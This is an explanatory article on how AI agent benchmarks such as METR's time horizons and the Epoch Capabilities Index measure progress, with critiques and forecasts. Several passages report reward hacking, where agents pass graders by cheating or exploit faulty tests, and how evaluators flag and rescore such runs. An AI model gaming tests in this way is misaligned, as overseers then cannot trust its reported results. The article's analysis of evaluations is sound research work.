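# AI agent benchmarks: how fast scores are rising, what drives them, and whether the rise will continue

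## What an agent benchmark measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a terminal for running commands or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading, which lets researchers compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. Most of the tasks come from computing, such as repairing a program, training a small machine-learning model, or finding a security hole. Scores have climbed quickly since 2024, and researchers disagree about how long the climb will last, partly because they disagree about what the scores mean.

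Many benchmarks report a percentage. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of problems from large open-source software projects such as Django, each with an automatic check, and a model's score is the share of problems it fixes. Such scores are useful only for a short time, because once models solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer separates better models from worse. Researchers call this saturation. A harder benchmark then replaces the saturated one, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a series of short lines that nobody can join into a long-term trend. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two measures designed to avoid this problem.

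### One agent, one task

METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduces METR's method with example tasks. One of them, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files.

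In one possible attempt, the model receives the written instruction and a list of the tools it may use. It replies with a command to list the files in the working directory. A separate program runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model opens a few of the examples, guesses at the rules, writes a script and runs it. The script crashes because one record lacks a field that all the others have. The model receives the error message, patches the script, compares its output with the examples, finds the dates in the wrong order and patches it again. After a few dozen such turns, the model submits its answer, and a scoring program marks it as a pass or a fail. People have only a minor role, such as when METR's staff review runs that look like reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the intended task.

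Much of what the benchmark tests is what an agent does after the first crash. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, though, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, concludes that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

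Developers can improve such a run in several places. One is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The model gets most of its knowledge of Python and file formats from this stage.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned reward. Researchers call a reward verifiable if an automatic check computes it, for example by running a test suite or comparing the result with a known answer. They call the task, tools and grader together an RL environment, which closely resembles the benchmark task above.

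Run-time compute is the computation used to run a finished model. More of it allows longer reasoning before each command, more steps, or several attempts from which to pick one.

The harness (METR calls it a "scaffold") is the program around the model in the story above. It supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and runs the loop of actions. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try each new model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a suitable harness before the real test. A published score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

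### How METR computes a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. The 2025 paper used 170: 66 single-step questions that take a person one to thirty seconds, 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection that take one minute to thirty hours, and seven eight-hour research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench collection. In one of the easiest tasks, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In one of the hardest, it rewrites a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming to make it thirty times faster.

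METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples). If METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate by a researcher or other expert. The RE-Bench problems have no natural end point, so METR sets their length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score that people reach in about that time.

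Next, each agent attempts every task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's later practice. That gives, for each task, a human time and a share of successful runs. Through these points METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones. With task length in base-2 logarithms, the form that the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) use in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve amounts to:

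p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length counts as the same step, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

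The same curve gives the 80% horizon. For p to be 0.8, b times the number of doublings between t and h must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original suite its horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings, and 1.39 divided by 3.4 gives a slope b of about 0.4. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, in which the same curve has a slope of about 0.58.)

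With a slope as shallow as 0.4, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so the model's success rate falls gradually, with no sharp cutoff. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a sixteen-hour one. The shallow slope also makes its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, only 27 minutes. With a steep slope of 2 and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be about three hours.

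Some of this shallowness is an artefact. A steep logistic curve implies almost no chance of failure on very short tasks, yet agents occasionally fail trivial ones, and a few such failures are enough to flatten the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests the effect on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by treating every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were strictly better. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact value of any single horizon.

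Measurement is also harder at the top of the range, because the method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus 4.6 had passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's estimated horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate roughly unchanged.

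### Reading a horizon

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

The tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work, so the figure also doesn't cover all work that takes a person two hours. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth from quite different starting levels.

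Even within software, how long a "two-hour" task takes depends on who does it. The timed professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that METR would rate at two hours could take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

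The 50% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent solves half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it solves each of them half the time, and actual results fall between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Separately, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar.

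METR also counts a task as long only if the work cannot be split up and done in parallel. An example is debugging a system where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models suggests that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for models fairly well overall. They did not assume a straight-line relation between the two, but found one that is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold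 increases. Some of the older models' progress on the chart may amount to less than it seems.

All of this holds for one collection of tasks. A satirical post, *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, shows how much the choice of tasks matters by applying the method to Microsoft Excel, which reaches a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks on 23 tasks the author picked.

### The dispute over the human times

Horizons are based on how long humans take to complete the tasks, so any error in those times affects every horizon. This is Nathan Witkin's main objection in *Against the METR graph*. He points out that METR recruited 140 people for the HCAST tasks, mostly through its employees' professional contacts. They made 563 attempts, but the 2025 paper used only the 286 successful ones, which he puts at about three per task. METR also paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Witkin concludes that the benchmark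 provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

The facts are not in dispute, but the faults do not all bias the results in the same direction. Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest tend to be the ones who never finish. This understates the models' time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a November 2026 re-analysis by ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

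Witkin's own account of the bonuses weakens the argument that hourly pay would have the opposite effect, lengthening the human times and making the models look more capable. The fastest person to complete a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time all participants spent on it. On a task averaging four hours, the bonus was four hours' pay, so anyone with a real chance of winning it had good reason to hurry.

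The small number of attempts per task mostly adds noise, and the noise is large. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. METR's attempted correction lowers these models' 50% horizons by roughly 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

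Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers, since about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR's March note says that 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its later, larger suite are public, as are all five RE-Bench problems. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, nearly all of it from removing the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

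According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, one of the 2025 paper's authors has defended its central findings against criticism of the method. METR now acknowledges in its public guide to the chart that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed lacked the context that a professional has on the job. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The complaint about who was timed remains unanswered.

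Witkin is right about the absolute horizon lengths. Any one of them could easily be off by a factor of two, so "five hours" is better read as "a few hours, for a freelancer". But his evidence doesn't justify dismissing the whole benchmark, because the growth rate barely depends on these choices. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong. Checking this would require data that ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release.

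The problem is worse for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but those lengths are also estimates.

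### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score without using human times. This score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks (41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). No model has been tested on all of them, so the index uses item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that can compare students who sat different exams. If some models have been tested on both benchmark A and benchmark B, their results show which is harder. Chains of such overlaps make it possible to compare an old model with a new one even when the two share no benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

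Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is close kin to METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on average on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The crucial difference from METR's curve is that Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores alone, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty beforehand by timing people on it. Epoch's procedure is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The published ECI is the middle of the range for capability, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% do little to narrow down its capability.

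Scores alone determine only relative positions, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets two models' values by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

This odd unit is the index's main weakness compared with a time horizon in hours. *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines which distances on the scale are equal, so a steady rise in ECI is steady only under that model's assumptions. But the index is broader than a time horizon, because it can include any benchmark with a numerical score, even if no one has timed a human on it.

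The same gain in ECI can raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts ECI values into expected scores. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their curves have very different slopes. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

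## How fast scores have risen

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, or 180 times as long. The table below shows METR's 50% horizons for leading models. The value for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the rest come from Lee's account of the METR chart in April 2026.

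| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

GPT-5's 3 hours is its value on METR's enlarged suite; on the original suite it was 2 hours 17 minutes.

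The horizon grew faster later in this period. It rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. But the faster rate depends heavily on the uncertain measurement for Opus 4.6, which METR's interval puts between 5.3 and 66 hours. The low end would mean a doubling every 4.7 months since o1, and the high end would mean one every 2.1 months.

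The speed surprised people who track these scores professionally. In mid-January 2026 the best published horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would raise it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she suspected that growth had sped up and forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. About five weeks later METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, that increase was already more than half of what she had expected for the whole year. She wrote in March that her forecast felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

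Developers have since released newer models, but a newer model is not always better to work with. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and judges it intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models. He still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

### The doubling time

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 7 months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

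By August 2025, time horizons appeared to be growing somewhat faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put their doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, with horizons reaching 8 hours by that summer, because developers were greatly scaling up RL. Developers did scale up RL, but this did not bring the very large jumps in time horizons.

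In January 2026 METR refitted the trend on its enlarged suite and got a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the full series. The full series combines new estimates for later models with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not rerun. The 196-day figure exactly matched the doubling time on the old suite, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. The poorer fit could come from a trend that steepened partway or from noise.

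The latest figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added tasks of up to 200 hours. According to summaries of the update, the doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
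| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | recent trend | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10 times (5.5 to 52) |

METR's two January figures come from the same chart and differ only in the trend line's start date, but they give very different forecasts. From 12 hours in February 2026, the full-series rate gives 44 hours a year later, and the rate since 2024 gives 206 hours.

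The November estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is a little slower than January's 89 days, but 89 days is well within the November interval, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. The interval excludes the old rate of 7 months.

The two ends of that interval give very different forecasts. According to the same summaries, METR's naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that puts the trend line at roughly 45 hours in November 2026. From there, the horizon would reach 200 hours in October 2027 at the slow end of the interval and in April 2027 at the fast end. By November 2027, the slow rate gives about 250 hours, or six working weeks, and the fast rate gives about 2,300 hours, which is more than a working year. By November 2028, the horizon would have grown 30-fold at the slow rate and about 2,700-fold at the fast rate. These calculations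 also treat the starting point as known, although it is uncertain.

The longest new tasks are also 200 hours long. If the extrapolation holds, METR will need another set of tasks by mid-2027, and probably earlier, because estimates become unreliable well before a model's horizon reaches the longest task.

### Tasks that cost more

In its November update, METR also reportedly found that agents do worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, which complicates the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. If the finding is right, two 20-hour tasks may differ a good deal in difficulty, and a suite of mostly cheap tasks will give longer horizons than one with many expensive tasks.

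METR has tried measuring agents by money instead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge how much effort each improvement took. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure very uncertain.

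Six models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so the best result is not wildly different from the time horizons. But the models started from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily, so few easy gains probably remained.

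### Why single benchmarks level off

Benchmark scores measured as percentages cannot grow exponentially for long because they cannot exceed 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI lists 35% for Claude 2 (July 2023), 47% for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 60% for o1-mini (September 2024) and 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025). Scores rose 27 points over the last ten months of that series, but even a much better model could add at most 13 more.

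METR's formula shows how a levelling score and an exponential trend can describe the same progress. Suppose a benchmark consists of tasks of a single length, and the best horizon doubles every D months. The logarithm of the horizon then rises in a straight line, and the success rate in month T is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(T − T₀)/D))

T₀ is the month in which the horizon equals the length of the tasks, and b is the slope of the model's success curve, assumed to stay constant. The score follows an S-curve over time. It hardly changes while the tasks are far too long for the models, rises fastest around T₀, and flattens as it nears 100%, even though the horizon grows by the same factor every month.

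How long a benchmark remains useful depends on how steeply its scores rise as models become more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, Epoch AI's published curves of benchmark score against the index imply that the best score on ARC-AGI takes about 17 months to go from 10% to 90%. The same rise takes about three and a half years on WeirdML, which has a much shallower curve.

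METR's trend avoids the ceiling because its suite covers many task lengths, and METR adds harder tasks when models catch up. An exponential trend doesn't prove that progress has no limit, because the first part of an S-curve looks just like one. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to the horizons themselves, since tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. It also reports no evidence of a slowdown so far. Its 2025 paper tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date), and both fitted much worse than an exponential. That comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it doesn't show what shape the later data have.

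### Measuring near the ceiling

The interval around a horizon estimate becomes lopsided when a model passes most of the suite. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the central estimate to five and a half times that estimate, because the suite had too few long tasks that the model reliably failed. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is very noisy, and adds that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

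Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, according to METR's March note, and the interval does not account for this. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the same problem on a different set of tasks, which were used to measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the S-curve no longer fitted well. The researchers could get even a rough estimate only by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would score zero on all of them.

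Cheating by models, known as reward hacking, adds another source of error. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs where a model may have cheated. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three different time horizons depending on how it scored the cheating.

Suppose an agent passes 30% of runs at a certain task length without cheating, passes another 30% by cheating, and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 43% if they discard the runs with cheating, and 60% if they accept them. The odds of success are 3.5 times as high at 60% as at 30%. Suppose also that accepting the cheating raises the odds by this factor at every task length, and that the slope is 0.4, like that of Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon would then be 3.1 doublings longer, or almost nine times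 as long, as it would be if cheating counted as failure.

Faulty grading can also distort percentage scores. If a tenth of a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, a model cannot legitimately score above 90%. A model that scores 95% was probably trained on the answers or found a way to pass the faulty tests. Benchmarks therefore need auditing. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro in 2026.

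One response is to use fewer and harder tasks. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks over ten business days (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a restricted budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Evaluators can learn a great deal about a strong model from such tasks, but five are too few to establish a long-term trend.

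### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has risen steadily, by 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report on OpenAI's figures. The two rates cover different periods and perhaps different models, so little can be concluded from the difference between them.

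The ECI can rise steadily while horizons rise exponentially, because the ECI behaves like a logarithm. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. Both doubling times fall inside METR's November interval.

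This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from the models that METR tested, so METR's growth rate is already built into the comparison. The broad index, which uses no human times, has kept rising while individual benchmarks saturated, and that rise is better evidence than the agreement.

### Whether progress has sped up

Horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which if anything makes the change look larger. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within that range, so it required less improvement than a tenfold gain suggests. The eighteenfold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 was above that range, where each doubling is harder.

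The measured 80% horizon has risen less steadily. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Mythos Preview's reached 4 hours in early 2026, according to Naam. Neither the apparent stall nor the ninefold rise that followed in about half a year is good evidence of the underlying pace, because METR changed its task suite between the two measurements and 80% horizons are very sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks.

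Epoch AI tested several measures for acceleration and found it on three, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent RL training on this kind of setup. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have deliberately pushed for improvement.

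Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That result reflects the models' ability at one point in time and gives little indication of how fast it is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks its own researchers' tasks over time, and reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, which could push the figures in either direction.

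The evidence that progress sped up again in 2026 is weaker than the evidence for a change around 2024. The ECI has risen at roughly the same rate since late 2024, and METR's latest doubling time is no shorter than its January one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, because METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

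## Four views of what comes next

Researchers who accept the same figures expect very different things from the next few years. Ajeya Cotra, the forecasting group AI Futures Project and Anthropic expect the trend to hold or steepen. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects scores to rise more slowly. The technology writer Ramez Naam, Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think rising scores are weak evidence of how well AI does real work. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and, in part, Ilya Sutskever think the way language models learn will keep them short of human ability. These views are about different questions, so several could be right at once.

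### The trend will hold or steepen

The simplest argument for this view is that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, even as developers made large changes to how they train models, and that many forecasters have guessed too low.

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was too low. On 5 March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

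The 12-hour figure was too noisy to justify that by itself, so she relied more on what agents had done. METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. With ten months to go, she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December.

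Her mistake was mostly in choosing which trend to extend. Extending the long-run trend gives about 20 hours at the end of 2026. Extending the 89-day doubling time, which METR published two weeks after her forecast, gives about 110. Her January median was close to the first figure, and her March guess was close to the second. Her January range was too narrow for someone who did not know which trend applied. It ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th, less than a threefold difference, while the two projections differed more than fivefold.

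The March guess may turn out too high. METR's November extrapolation reaches nearly 60 hours at the end of 2026, which is well above her January 80th percentile but well below 100 hours.

Cotra also argues that growth might steepen. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they routinely divide a month-long project, and nearly every project that takes years is a collection of shorter ones. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some of them could act as managers and split a project among the others, so that no single agent would need to hold the whole project in memory. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

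The AI Futures Project makes more specific forecasts. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For most of the time since, the group thought the scenario had predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%. Forecasters have therefore overestimated progress as well as underestimated it.

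In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

By August the group had also lost some confidence in forecasting from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

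The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR reported on its investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than compete without AI, even with the best researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

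They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to try), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their uplift, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The extra uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
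| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods depend on evidence from Anthropic. The February date also relies on keeping only the runs that match the speed-up, which are extreme cases of a model that had just failed. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why it failed. The simpler methods are biased the other way, since most of them ignore any further acceleration from automation.

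Even people who follow these questions full time have made large revisions to their forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

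Anthropic's public position is more guarded. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much." METR saw no significant limit on computing power, data or algorithmic progress in the next 12 months. It also said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, according to extracts that Zvi published.

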